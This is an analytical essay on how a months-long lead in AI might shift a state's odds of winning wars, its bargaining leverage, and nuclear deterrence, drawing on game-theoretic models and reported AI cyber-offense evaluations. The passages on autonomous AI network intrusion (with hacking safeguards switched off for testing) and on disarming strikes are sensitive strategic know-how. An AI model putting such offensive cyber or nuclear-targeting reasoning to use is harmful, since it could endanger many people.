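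With those caveats, a study by Rotte and Schmidt, which Jia and Skaperdas describe, is a reason to be cautious about treating AI as a simple multiplier of strength. It found that better leadership raised an attacker's chance of winning a battle by about 45 percentage points and better intelligence about the enemy raised it by about 26, while better technology had no clear effect. If that result holds up, AI might help an army more by improving its intelligence than by improving its weapons.

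### From battles to wars

Hwang's estimates are for battles, which normally last a day or two. A war can contain hundreds of battles, and there are reasons to expect either a higher or a lower m for a whole war.

If battles were independent, luck would tend to even out over a long war and the stronger side's advantage would grow. For example, if the leader has a 0.56 chance of winning each of 11 battles, and whoever wins the most battles wins the war, the leader has a 0.65 chance of winning the war. An m of 1 in each battle becomes an m of about 2.7 for the war.

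But battles aren't independent. A state that loses the first few can call up reserves, change its tactics or look for allies, all of which reduce the value of an early advantage. It can also refuse to fight where it expects to lose. Hwang's data cover only battles that took place, so they probably include too few hopeless cases, because armies managed to avoid some of them. Statistical tests on whole disputes, which a later section covers, avoid some of these problems but use much cruder measures of strength.

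Nobody has an estimate of m from experience for a war between two states with AI. A range from 1 to about 3.5 seems reasonable for the example, and gives the leader a chance of winning between 0.56 and 0.69. For the chance to reach 0.9, such a war would have to be far more predictable than the battles of the Second World War, or the leader's strength ratio would have to be well above 1.25.

### The case for smooth change

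The best reason to expect the leader's overall advantage to grow gradually is that a war has many parts. Suppose the rival relies on ten military networks with different levels of protection, and the leader's AI either breaks into a network or fails completely. As the AI improves, it can break into the better protected networks too, so the advantage grows with each one. The same goes for different weapons and fronts.

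Rivals also adapt. Once the leader has used a software flaw in an attack, the rival can look for it and repair it, and the leader then needs another. Recent experience in civilian computing offers some support for this. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported in September that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates since an intelligence warning about AI in June, and that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. But the official whose warning Martin reported expected attacks to grow, because defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. So adaptation may only delay the leader's advantage.

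Tests on a variety of tasks also tend to show gradual gains. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular compared how well two generations of OpenAI's models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, found and exploited flaws in real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category. These are large improvements for one generation, but a rival with the older model would still have had some success at most levels.

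### The case for sudden jumps

Some tasks succeed only if every step does. A cyberattack may require an intruder to get into a network, steal passwords, move to a better-protected machine and take control of it, and failing at any one of these steps can end the attack. If an attack has 32 steps, an AI that completes each with 90% reliability finishes the whole attack about 3% of the time, while one with 99% reliability finishes it 72% of the time. An AI that can retry failed steps will do better, but its chance of finishing still rises steeply with per-step reliability.

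The clearest example comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on the hardest simulated company network the institute had built, which had no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded without human help in every run they completed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 12, because an unrelated technical fault stopped its twelfth. The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

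AISI first reported in April that a model had beaten its much easier simulation of a small and weakly defended company network. A rival nine months behind the best models in December would have been at the level of March, when no model was known to beat even that network, while the leader could beat the harder one every time.

AISI's test still falls well short of showing that a state could do this to an enemy's military. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, but a government that controlled the model could do the same without much difficulty. Other limits are more important. Thesis9 notes that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, and that no security team was watching the simulated network. AISI likewise said that its earlier test networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. Even a fairly inattentive security team could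 make a large difference. With a 2% chance of catching the intruder at each of 32 steps, it would stop nearly half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

The jump from never to always also depends on the difficulty of this network. Irregular's results for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra show no such jump, and progress was more gradual on AISI's easier network. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the 32-step attack in three of ten attempts, and a newer version finished it in six.

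A sudden jump in one ability would decide a war only if the rest of the war depended on it. A leader that could disable the rival's entire command system might win quickly, but one that could only break into its supply records would gain much less. The need for everything to work at once is greatest in a strike meant to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons (see the section on nuclear retaliation).

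An analyst can combine a smooth curve with a jump. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that a cyberattack cripples the rival's forces and makes victory certain, and that the leader otherwise wins with probability 0.66, the figure for m at 3. The leader's overall chance is then about 0.70, the value assumed in the bargaining example. With m at 1, the cyberattack would need about a one-in-three chance of working to give the same result. Splitting the estimate this way makes it easier to argue about, since analysts can use evidence on old battles for the curve and evidence on hacking for the jump.

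## From the odds of winning to the terms of a settlement

When the nine-month lead is at its peak, the leader's chance of winning is between about 0.56 and 0.69. Whether those odds get the leader better terms depends on what it already has, since the rival can refuse any demand the leader wouldn't fight for.

Powell (1996), in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, builds this into the bargaining model by adding the status quo share, q. He calls a state dissatisfied if it would rather fight than keep what it has, and satisfied otherwise. The leader expects p − c_A from a war, so it is dissatisfied when

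p − c_A > q

In the example, q is 0.5 and the leader's war costs are 0.1, so the leader gains from war only if p exceeds 0.6. Below that threshold, the rival can safely refuse the leader's demands because the leader would be worse off if it carried out a threat of war. The terms therefore stay at 0.5 as p rises from 0.5 to 0.6.

The nine-month lead could fall on either side of this threshold, depending on the decisiveness parameter m. If m is 1, the leader's chance of winning peaks at 0.56 and the leader gains nothing from its lead. If m is 3, the chance peaks at 0.66 and the rival has to concede something. The lead crosses the threshold at an m of about 1.8, well inside the plausible range of 1 to 3.5, so we can't tell from the evidence of old battles whether a nine-month lead would bring any leverage.

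Even with m at 3, the threat is credible only for a limited time. In the fielding example, the leader's chance of winning rises above 0.6 after about five months and falls below it after about 35. The leader may keep some of its gains after that, because the new division becomes the status quo and the rival would have to be willing to fight to reverse it. By month 45 the odds are even again, and the rival would fight rather than let the leader keep more than 0.6. A leader with a share of 0.56 could therefore keep all of it, while one with a share of 0.76 would have to give back at least 0.16.

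### Who gains from avoiding war

A peaceful settlement saves the two states 0.2 in war costs. The bargaining rule, meaning who makes offers and what happens after a refusal, determines who gets that saving. As Slantchev points out, the basic model implies that a new division will lie somewhere in the bargaining range, but not where. Three simple rules cover the possibilities:

- If the rival makes the final offer, it concedes just enough to stop the leader from fighting, which is p − c_A.
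- If the leader makes the final offer, it demands the most that the rival would concede, which is p + c_B.
- If they split the saving evenly, the leader gets the midpoint of the range, which is p when both sides have the same costs.

| Leader's chance of winning | Rival makes the final offer | Even split of the saving | Leader makes the final offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
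| 0.56 (m = 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Just above 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 0.66 (m = 3) | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

If the rival makes the final offer, the leader's share rises smoothly from 0.5 once p passes the threshold. Under the other two rules, it jumps at the threshold to 0.6 or 0.7. Above the threshold, each 0.01 increase in p adds 0.01 to the leader's share under all three rules, until the leader has everything.

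The jump happens because a tiny change in the odds changes what happens if the rival refuses. When p is just below 0.6, a rival that refuses keeps half the prize. When p is just above 0.6, refusing leads to a war worth only 0.3 to the rival, so it would concede up to 0.7 of the prize to avoid one.

An analyst who splits the saving evenly without checking the threshold will find leverage where there is none. At p = 0.56, that calculation gives the leader 0.56, although its threat to fight isn't credible. The same mistake can occur in ordinary bargaining. Suppose two people would normally share $100 equally, but one of them could walk away and collect $30 elsewhere. The mistaken calculation gives that person $65, which is the $30 plus half of the remaining $70. But nobody would give up $50 to collect $30, so the outside offer should make no difference. *An Outside Option Experiment* (Binmore,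 Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested the principle that such an offer matters only if the person would take it, and the results supported it. A laboratory bargain differs greatly from an international crisis, but the same reasoning applies to a threat to fight that isn't credible.

### Which rule fits a crisis

In Powell's model, the two states can take turns making offers indefinitely, and the terms are the same as if the rival had made the final offer. The rival never offers more than the minimum needed to prevent an attack. The leader therefore gains nothing by holding out for more, and it loses because the old division stays in place while it waits.

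In *Does Private Information Lead to Delay or War in Crisis Bargaining?*, Leventoğlu and Tarar (2008) trace this result to timing. In Powell's model, a state can attack only when it is responding to an offer, so the rival can refuse the leader's demand knowing that the leader cannot attack until the next round. The leader therefore, oddly, asks for slightly less than it expects to get from war.

Leventoğlu and Tarar instead let either side attack at any time. If both sides care little about the future, whoever makes the first offer gets the whole saving, so at p = 0.66 the leader gets 0.56 or 0.76. If both are patient, almost any division in the bargaining range is possible. In the example, a side is patient if it values having something in the next round at least about half as much as having it now. Most governments would meet that standard if the rounds were a few weeks apart. Leventoğlu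 and Tarar argue that patient states would probably settle near the end of the range that favours the dissatisfied side, which would mean a large jump at the threshold. Their argument is suggestive at best, because it depends on both sides expecting the dissatisfied state to fight when it would be equally willing to wait.

Real negotiations rarely have an obvious final offer. In the Agadir Crisis of 1911, which Leventoğlu and Tarar use as an example, Germany sent a gunboat to Morocco and demanded all of the French Congo in return for accepting a French protectorate. After several offers and counteroffers, it settled for much less. Leventoğlu (2022), in *Bargaining Power in Crisis Bargaining*, notes that researchers hardly agree on who should make the offers in these models, or whether a state can make another after a refusal, and that the choice strongly affects the predictions. For a leader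 with a 0.66 chance of winning, the defensible prediction is a share between 0.56 and 0.76.

The leader can also avoid the threshold with a fait accompli, a change that it makes first and that stands unless the rival goes to war to reverse it. Powell explains that Fearon's game, in which the leader could take 0.6 even at p = 0.5, describes this case. The leader doesn't have to be willing to start a war, because the rival would have to start it. With a fait accompli at p = 0.56, the leader could take 0.66, so its leverage is 0.06.

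Whether a state can take a prize without its rival's agreement depends on the prize. It might be able to occupy an uninhabited island before anyone could stop it, but it can't get better terms of trade unless the rival agrees. In Powell's model, any use of force to change the status quo leads directly to war. An analyst therefore needs to know whether the old division would survive if one side refused a proposed settlement. A small AI lead may bring nothing if the old division would survive, but even a small lead brings a small gain if it wouldn't.

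In all these versions, a rival that knows the leader's strength and costs concedes whatever is needed to avoid war. Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), thinks this produces strange readings of history. During 1939, British leaders became more certain of what Hitler wanted, and this made them less willing to satisfy him. To explain such cases, a model must include the rival's worry about what the leader will do with its gains, which the simple model leaves out.

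### What moves the threshold

The threshold at which the leader's threat becomes credible depends on the leader's war costs, not the rival's. The rival's costs affect only how much the leader gains once that threshold is passed.

| Leader's costs | Rival's costs | Threshold for p | Leader's share just above it, if the rival makes the final offer | Even split | If the leader makes the final offer |
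|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.575 | 0.65 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.80 |

If AI halved the leader's costs, the nine-month lead would just pass the threshold even with m at 1. AI that doubled the damage to the rival would not help a leader below the threshold, though it could help one above it a lot. So reducing the leader's own costs may matter more for its credibility than increasing the damage to the rival.

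Risk aversion on the leader's side raises the threshold, because war is a gamble, the present division is certain, and a cautious government values half the prize at more than half the value of the whole. Powell's condition then becomes p − c_A > U(q), where U(q) is what the present share is worth to the leader. If half the prize is worth 0.6 to it, p has to exceed 0.7, and the nine-month lead falls short even with m at 3.5. A risk-averse rival will concede more than p + c_B to avoid a war, so it has more to lose once the leader's threat becomes credible. The leader is therefore in the strongest position when it is comfortable with risk and its rival isn't.

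The present division is also sometimes the wrong starting point. Powell's *Bargaining in the Shadow of Power* (1996) covers disputes in which an agreement would create something new, such as trade that the dispute now prevents. In these disputes, the leader's threat matters only if war would bring it more than it could get by negotiating with war ruled out. Suppose each state now gets 0.4, and an agreement would raise the total from 0.8 to 1. If fighting were impossible, two patient states would split the gain and get 0.5 each. The leader therefore still needs p to exceed 0.6, not the 0.5 one would calculate from its current 0.4.

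### Terms that already reflect the AI lead

The existing terms may already reflect expected AI progress. Allies and trading partners that expect the leader to get stronger may align with it early, so that it holds 0.6 of the disputed influence before any negotiation starts. The threshold for demanding more is then 0.7, so a leader with a 0.66 chance of winning can't do so. It would gain from threats only if its AI turned out to be much more useful in war than everyone had expected.

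Powell suggests that power and benefits are probably correlated. If so, the states with the best odds often have the least to gain by threatening war, because they already have favourable terms. A state that holds less than its strength would justify can gain more easily. With a status quo share of 0.45, the leader's threshold would be 0.55, and a nine-month lead would be enough even with m at 1. Powell also uses the gap between p and q to predict when states that are unsure of each other's costs will go to war, and researchers have tried to test this prediction on past conflicts.

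An AI lead can also be valuable to a state that makes no demands. Suppose a state holds 0.7 of the prize and has an even chance of winning a war. Its rival is the dissatisfied side, because it would rather fight than let the state keep more than 0.6. If an AI lead raises the state's chance of winning to 0.66, the rival would let it keep up to 0.76, so it can keep its 0.7. The lead produces no new concessions, but it is worth at least 0.1 to the state, which could otherwise have kept at most 0.6 without a war.

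### Prizes that cannot be divided

All these calculations assume that the states can divide the prize. Suppose instead that the prize is a single naval base, which the rival holds and the two states cannot share. With costs of 0.1 each, the leader would fight for the base if p were above 0.1, and the rival would fight to keep it if p were below 0.9. Between those values, whichever state had to go without the base would rather fight. As the leader gets stronger, the outcome changes from the rival keeping the base, to war, to the rival giving it up.

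This also implies that two evenly matched states with low war costs would always fight over such a prize. Fearon doubts that many prizes are like this, since states can pay each other. In 1898, for example, President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. In the naval base example, with p at 0.66, the rival would sell for any price above 0.24 and the leader would pay up to 0.44. At even odds, the price would have been between 0.4 and 0.6, so the AI lead lowers both ends of that range by 0.16.

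Fearon also suggests taking turns with a prize or drawing lots for it, as Mafia bosses have done to share out construction contracts. He admits such schemes are often unworkable. The Franco-Prussian War began with a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, and Spain and other countries would not have accepted two kings who alternated every few years. But he thinks the obstacle is usually domestic politics and convention, rather than anything about the prize itself.

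Powell argues that even a truly indivisible prize leaves room for a deal, because the two states could hold a lottery with the same odds as the war. At p = 0.66, the lottery would be worth 0.66 to the leader and 0.34 to the rival, compared with 0.56 and 0.24 for fighting. Both would prefer the lottery beforehand, but after the draw the loser would have nothing and would do better by going to war. Powell compares this to arbitration, which saves the parties the cost of a trial only if the loser can't go to court anyway.

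He concludes that indivisibility is really a commitment problem, because the states lack a way to hold the loser to the result. This seems right for rational states. When a prize supposedly can't be shared, it is more useful for an analyst to ask whether a third party could enforce a sale or a lottery, since that might prevent a war that no change in the odds would prevent.

### What an analyst has to state

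A claim that an AI lead would win particular terms needs a value for each of these inputs. The values from the main example are in brackets.

- The leader's present share, or what it could get by negotiating if war were impossible (0.5).
- Its chance of winning without the AI lead and with it (0.5, and between 0.56 and 0.69).
- Each side's war costs, as a fraction of what the prize is worth to it (0.1).
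- Each government's attitude to risk (neutral).
- What happens if the rival refuses (the present division stands).
- Who gets the saving from avoiding war (unknown, so all three rules apply).
- Whether the states can divide the prize or pay for it (they can).
- Whether conceding part of the prize would change the odds in a later war (it wouldn't).

Powell explicitly makes the last assumption in his model. It would fail if the rival were giving up chip factories or territory with military value, because each concession would make the leader's next demand harder to refuse.

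### Common errors

A 20-point rise in the leader's odds of winning can improve its settlement terms by more or less than 20 points. With the values above, a rise in p from 0.4 to 0.6 gains the leader nothing, while a rise from 0.5 to 0.7 gains it 10, 20 or 30 points, depending on the bargaining rule. A 20-point rise brings a 20-point gain under every rule only if p starts above the threshold and the leader has at least 20 points left to gain.

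Extrapolating from a small lead is just as risky. If a leader with a 0.58 chance of winning demands concessions and gets none, that is poor evidence about what it could get at 0.62. The opposite mistake is to see a large concession when its chance of winning passes 0.6 and expect another from the next small improvement in AI. Most of the first concession came from the threat becoming credible, which the next improvement would not repeat.

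Averaging over uncertain odds can also mislead. Suppose an analyst thinks m is equally likely to be 1 or 3, so the leader's chance of winning is either 0.56 or 0.66. The average is about 0.61, which is just above the threshold and suggests a share of 0.61 if the two sides split the saving evenly. But if the governments know the true value of m, the leader gets 0.50 in one case and 0.66 in the other, for an average of 0.58. A share of 0.61 would be correct only if the governments were as uncertain as the analyst and so based their decisions on the average.

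## When the rival can retaliate with nuclear weapons

War costs of 0.1 are far too low if the rival can destroy the leader's cities. The United States and China, the two states furthest ahead in AI, both have nuclear weapons. Second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack, protects a nuclear state from a stronger opponent. A rival with this capability can lose the war and still leave the winner much worse off than before.

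Let r be the chance that a war brings nuclear retaliation, and D the damage that retaliation would do to the leader, in the same units as the prize. The leader's threat of all-out war is then credible only if

p − c_A − rD > q

Suppose AI has made the leader's victory certain and D is 5, meaning that retaliation would do the leader damage equal to five times the value of the whole prize. War is then worth 1 − 0.1 − 5r to the leader, which already holds 0.5 without fighting, so it gains from war only if r is below 8%. If the leader's chance of winning is instead 0.66 (the nine-month lead with m at 3), r has to be below 1.2%.

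| Damage from retaliation | Highest tolerable r if p = 0.66 | Highest tolerable r if p = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the prize | 6% | 40% |
| 5 times the prize | 1.2% | 8% |
| 20 times the prize | 0.3% | 2% |
| 100 times the prize | 0.06% | 0.4% |

A D of 5 is low for most disputes. Powell's (2003) *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* cites an estimate that one 20-kiloton bomb, small by modern standards, would kill 40,000 people in a sparsely populated city without civil defence. Few governments would value an island or a trade concession at even a fifth of that loss.

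Nuclear retaliation limits the leader's leverage because the leader's probability of winning, p, can't go above 1, so beyond some point better armies don't help. If the rival makes the final offer, a leader certain to win would get 0.9 of the prize from a rival without nuclear weapons. A 5% chance of retaliation reduces that to 0.65, and at 8% the leader gets nothing beyond the half it already has. The rival would presumably suffer terribly in a nuclear war too, which would make it concede more if the leader's threat were credible but wouldn't affect whether the threat is credible.

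### A strike that has to work everywhere

The leader could try to lower r by destroying the rival's nuclear weapons at the start of the war. Suppose it has to destroy 200 targets and destroys each one independently with probability s. The probability that it destroys all of them is s²⁰⁰. Keeping the chance of retaliation below 8% requires an s of about 99.96%.

| Reliability per target | Chance of destroying all 200 | Average number of survivors | Value of war to the leader (D = 5) |
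|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 13% | 2 | −3.43 |
| 99.9% | 82% | 0.2 | about 0 |
| 99.96% | 92% | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| 99.99% | 98% | 0.02 | 0.80 |

At a destruction rate of 99.9%, the leader would have an 82% chance of escaping retaliation, but it would still do much better to keep its half of the prize. Missile defence would help by stopping some of the weapons that survived the strike. A leader that destroyed 99% of targets and intercepted 90% of the remaining weapons would have the same 82% chance. To reach 92%, it would have to intercept about 96% of them.

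Attacks on real targets wouldn't succeed or fail independently, which could help or hurt the leader. If failures tend to happen together, the same average reliability gives a better chance of complete success. In the extreme case, a single system works against every target 99% of the time and against none otherwise, so the chance of complete success is 99% instead of 13%. A cyberattack on the rival's whole command network might be a little like that.

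A shared weakness can also add to the risk from ordinary failures. If there is a one-in-ten chance that decoys have fooled the leader's entire surveillance system, the chance of complete success is at most 90%, however well everything else works. That alone puts r above 8%. The first strikes might also alert the rival's remaining forces and make them harder to hit.

The leader couldn't confirm its estimate beforehand either. To be 95% confident that reliability was at least 99.96%, it would need about 7,500 realistic tests in a row without a failure.

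These calculations treat one surviving weapon as just as bad as fifty. That assumption is disputed, as Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, explained in a March 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Most academics who study the question think that a strike destroying 90% of an arsenal achieves little, since the other 10% would still devastate the attacker. American policy has long followed damage limitation, the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20.

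The second view makes the requirement less extreme. If the leader lost 0.5 for each surviving weapon, and so 5 for ten, the reliability needed per target would fall from 99.96% to 99.6%. Even then, fewer than one weapon could survive on average. Survivors also differ greatly in how many warheads they carry, and a single submarine can carry as many as 200.

### Competing in risk

The economist Thomas Schelling argued that even when starting a nuclear war would be suicidal for both sides, a state can use its nuclear weapons to win concessions by credibly threatening to raise the risk of a war that nobody chooses. Powell turned this argument into a formal model. An accident or a misread warning could start such a war during a crisis. Each side can prolong the crisis a little longer or escalate it, hoping the other will find the danger too great and give in.

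Powell defines a state's resolve as the greatest risk of nuclear attack it would run to be sure of prevailing. Suppose prevailing would gain the state g, and giving in would leave it no worse off than before. Running a risk of r is worthwhile as long as

g(1 − r) − Dr ≥ 0

so the greatest risk it will run is g / (g + D). With D at 5, a leader trying to gain the rival's half of the prize would risk up to 9.1%, and one trying to gain a tenth of the prize would risk only 2%.

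The formula doesn't contain p, the chance of winning a conventional war, so a leader with a 0.66 chance will accept the same risk as one with a 0.5 chance, unless its lead in AI also changes what it stands to gain or lose. If the rival would lose its half of the prize by giving in and keep it by holding out, it will risk up to 0.5/5, or 10%. If giving in would also bring down its government, raising its total loss to 3, it would risk up to 3/5, or 60%.

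Powell compares such a crisis to an auction in which the bids are amounts of risk. The state willing to bid more prevails, but both states run the risk reached when the loser drops out. When everyone knows which state has more resolve, the other gives in at the start and there is no crisis. Crises happen when each state thinks it might outbid the other. Even then, states usually stop well short of the most risk they would accept, because holding on longer doesn't guarantee success. In one of Powell's examples, a state that would accept a risk of up to 10% runs a risk of about 1.5%.

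AI could improve missile defences, which would reduce the expected damage. In the example, halving D would raise the risk the leader was willing to run from 9.1% to 17%, and cutting D by 90% would raise it to 50%. But Powell finds that moderately good defences make little difference against a small nuclear state with much more resolve.

Defences against nuclear weapons can make a nuclear attack more likely. A state with better defences pushes harder, and as the two sides' resolve becomes more equal, it is less clear which should give in. In Powell's model, defences have to be almost perfect before the chance of an attack falls below what it would be without them. This is true even if the defended state correctly judges how well its defences work.

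### When more force means more risk

The simple auction leaves out military strength, which seems too extreme. Powell returned to the problem in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015), where using more force improves a state's chance of prevailing but also makes escalation more likely. The challenger decides how much force to use, and the defender then decides how much nuclear risk that force will carry, for example by changing the alert level of its own forces.

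Suppose the leader wants the rival's half of the prize, D is 5, and the ordinary costs of fighting are small enough to ignore. The chances below are only illustrative.

| Leader's operation | Chance of prevailing if there is no escalation | Risk of nuclear war | Value to the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited force | 50% | 1% | 0.20 |
| Full force | 90% | 6% | 0.12 |
| Limited force, made more effective by AI | 70% | 1% | 0.30 |
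| The same, after the rival raises the risk | 70% | 3% | 0.19 |

The leader does better with a limited operation than with its whole army. An AI lead is valuable if it makes the limited operation more likely to succeed without making it more dangerous. However, the rival can cancel that gain by adding two percentage points to the nuclear risk. The rival would bear that risk too, so it will do this only if it cares enough about the outcome. So in Powell's model, a challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to have the greater resolve. In the same model, a sharper trade-off between force and risk also makes intense fighting less likely but low-level fighting more likely.

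Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, argues that using more force can sometimes lower the risk of a war turning nuclear, because accidents and misjudgements take time to happen and one-sided wars tend to end sooner. Using the numbers behind one of Schram's figures, a war between equals has a 9.1% chance of turning nuclear. That falls to 3.5% if one side has a 0.9 chance of winning, but only to 8.2% if that side's chance is 0.66, so a nine-month lead wouldn't make much difference. Schram thinks this helps explain why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian revolution of 1956 so forcefully.

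Schram also questions whether a government can adjust nuclear risk as openly as Powell assumes. In the *Appendix For “Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance”* (2025), he points out that a defender could falsely claim to have made its forces more dangerous. An opponent can see troops and tanks more easily than it can see such a change.

But Schram's model covers only disputes in which neither side would deliberately launch nuclear weapons. The fastest way for an AI leader to win might be to disable the rival's command networks. A short war fought that way could be more dangerous than a long one, because the rival could easily mistake the disabling of its networks for the start of an attack on its nuclear forces.

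*Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that conventional threats can coerce a nuclear-armed state if, among other conditions, the challenger has an operation that can succeed without reaching the level of escalation it wants to avoid. AI that improved targeting or planning might give the state with the AI lead more such operations, but that state would still have to judge correctly what its rival would tolerate.

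### Fearon's case that vulnerability will last

In his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that AI will not free any state from the danger of nuclear retaliation. To do so, AI would have to enable either a disarming strike or a nearly perfect defence, and he considers both unlikely, even with AI far more intelligent than people.

Fearon doubts that even a very advanced AI could reliably estimate a disarming strike's chance of success. His main reason is that the strike would involve thousands of uncertain steps, many of them dependent on hardware, and nobody could rehearse it against the real target. A more intelligent AI would help with the planning, but it couldn't supply data from a war that has never happened. A government that launched the strike would therefore be risking retaliation against its cities on the basis of an estimate it couldn't check.

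He also expects the rival to respond. It could disperse its forces, add decoys, isolate its command systems from outside networks or find ways to deliver weapons that missile defences can't stop. Many of these measures don't require advanced AI. Fearon draws on Edward Geist's *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), which goes further and argues that combining data from many sensors to find every weapon may be computationally intractable, meaning that no computer could do it in a usable amount of time. Geist adds that the defender can make the problem harder through deception. Winter-Levy agreed that the problem is very hard but didn't endorse the claim that it may be intractable.

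If nuclear powers remain vulnerable to each other's weapons, their conflicts over vital interests will stay more like auctions than wrestling matches, to use Fearon's comparison. The stronger wrestler can win even if they care less about winning. In a nuclear crisis, a state that is losing on the battlefield can still raise the risk of nuclear war, so how much each side cares about the outcome matters at least as much as its conventional strength.

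Fearon's main example is North Korea. It has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. American military superiority hasn't forced it to stop its weapons programme either. Winter-Levy puts the combined economic advantage of the United States and South Korea over North Korea at about a thousand to one. This makes it hard to believe that AI-driven economic growth alone would give a state control over a nuclear rival.

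The North Korean example is ambiguous, since nobody invaded the country in the five decades between the Korean War and its first nuclear test. It has a powerful neighbour in China, and Fearon notes that its conventional missiles could do great damage to Seoul. Still, the example supports the narrower claim that a vast advantage in wealth and weapons doesn't easily win concessions on matters a nuclear-armed government considers vital.

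### The case that AI could expose hidden weapons

Much of a nuclear state's security depends on concealment. Submarines are hard to find, and trucks carrying missiles can move between hiding places. AI might weaken both protections by picking out faint patterns in huge amounts of sensor data. Some writers go further, including Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expects superintelligence to defeat nuclear deterrents altogether.

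Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a disarming strike has been out of reach because the attacker has to spend much more than the defender. If a new missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the side with the missiles can always stay ahead. Pimpale thinks that AI could cut the leader's military hardware costs by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s, while the costs of a rival without the AI would stay the same, and that the leader could then afford enough satellites, underwater drones and interceptors to overcome the rival's protections.

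This is a serious reply to Fearon, since countermeasures don't help a rival that can't afford enough of them. But the numbers in Pimpale's illustration don't quite support it, because they assume the price of an interceptor falls a hundredfold, to $100,000. A tenfold reduction would only bring the price down to that of a missile.

Pimpale's cost data come from two American space launch companies, where research, development and administration make up about half to two-thirds of spending. If AI made all of that free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the reduction would have to come from components and production, which Pimpale expects to get cheaper but which are harder to automate.

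A leader nine months ahead would also need years to build such systems, and the rival could see many of them under construction.

### Winter-Levy and Lalwani's assessment

Winter-Levy and Lalwani think that second-strike capabilities will probably survive. Submarines look safest, because an attacker would have to search tens of millions of square miles of noisy ocean and find every submarine at once. Mobile launchers look more exposed because AI is already good at sorting through satellite images, though cheap measures such as netting and decoys could offset much of the attacker's advantage.

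They find the danger from cyberattacks on command systems hardest to judge. These systems have several backups, and an attacker couldn't test its methods on the real network without risking a response. Even cutting a government off from its forces might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry sealed instructions from the prime minister in case the state has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system designed to retaliate automatically if its leadership had been killed.

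Their confidence depends on how quickly rivals adapt. If AI improved faster than a rival could protect its forces, an attack could look feasible for a time. A sudden improvement in analysing existing intelligence would be especially worrying because the rival might not notice it. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the United States was at times much better at tracking Soviet submarines than people generally realise, though never good enough for a disarming strike. Political caution can also matter. The United States didn't attack the Soviet Union while it alone had nuclear weapons.

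The cyber risk looks more serious than it did in March. By December, as described earlier, AI models were reliably breaking into a simulated company network that earlier models had failed to breach, though a nuclear command system would be a much harder target.

Rendall and colleagues warned in October that fear of a disarming strike could make governments quick to fire in a crisis, even if no such strike would work. Winter-Levy notes that states may also delegate launch authority or drive their mobile launchers faster, and both measures make accidents more likely. In the model, that raises r, so an AI lead that frightened the rival could leave the leader with less leverage than before.

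### Do larger arsenals win crises?

AI might reduce the damage from retaliation without eliminating it. Whether that would bring any leverage depends partly on whether nuclear superiority does, an older dispute in which two statistical studies from 2013 reached opposite conclusions.

In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, the political scientist Matthew Kroenig examined 20 crises between nuclear states, counting each pair of opponents once from each side for a total of 52 observations. States with more warheads than their opponent achieved their aims about 54% of the time, and states with fewer did so about 15% of the time. This relationship held after he controlled for conventional military strength. Kroenig argues that a state will run more risk if it expects to suffer less in a nuclear war. This fits the formula for resolve, in which such a state has a lower D.

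In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied more than 200 military threats from 1918 to 2001 meant to make another state change its behaviour. Threats from nuclear states worked about 20% of the time, and threats from other states about 32%. After allowing for other differences, they found that nuclear states were no more likely to succeed. They argue that threats work best when a state can seize what it wants and can carry out the threat with little harm to itself, and that nuclear weapons are poorly suited to both.

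The studies contradict each other less directly than they seem to. Kroenig compared the arsenals of nuclear states and counted successful defence as well as successful coercion, while Sechser and Fuhrmann asked whether having nuclear weapons helps a state coerce others. In a later book chapter, *Standoffs*, Sechser and Fuhrmann addressed the claim that superiority makes coercive threats more effective and remained sceptical.

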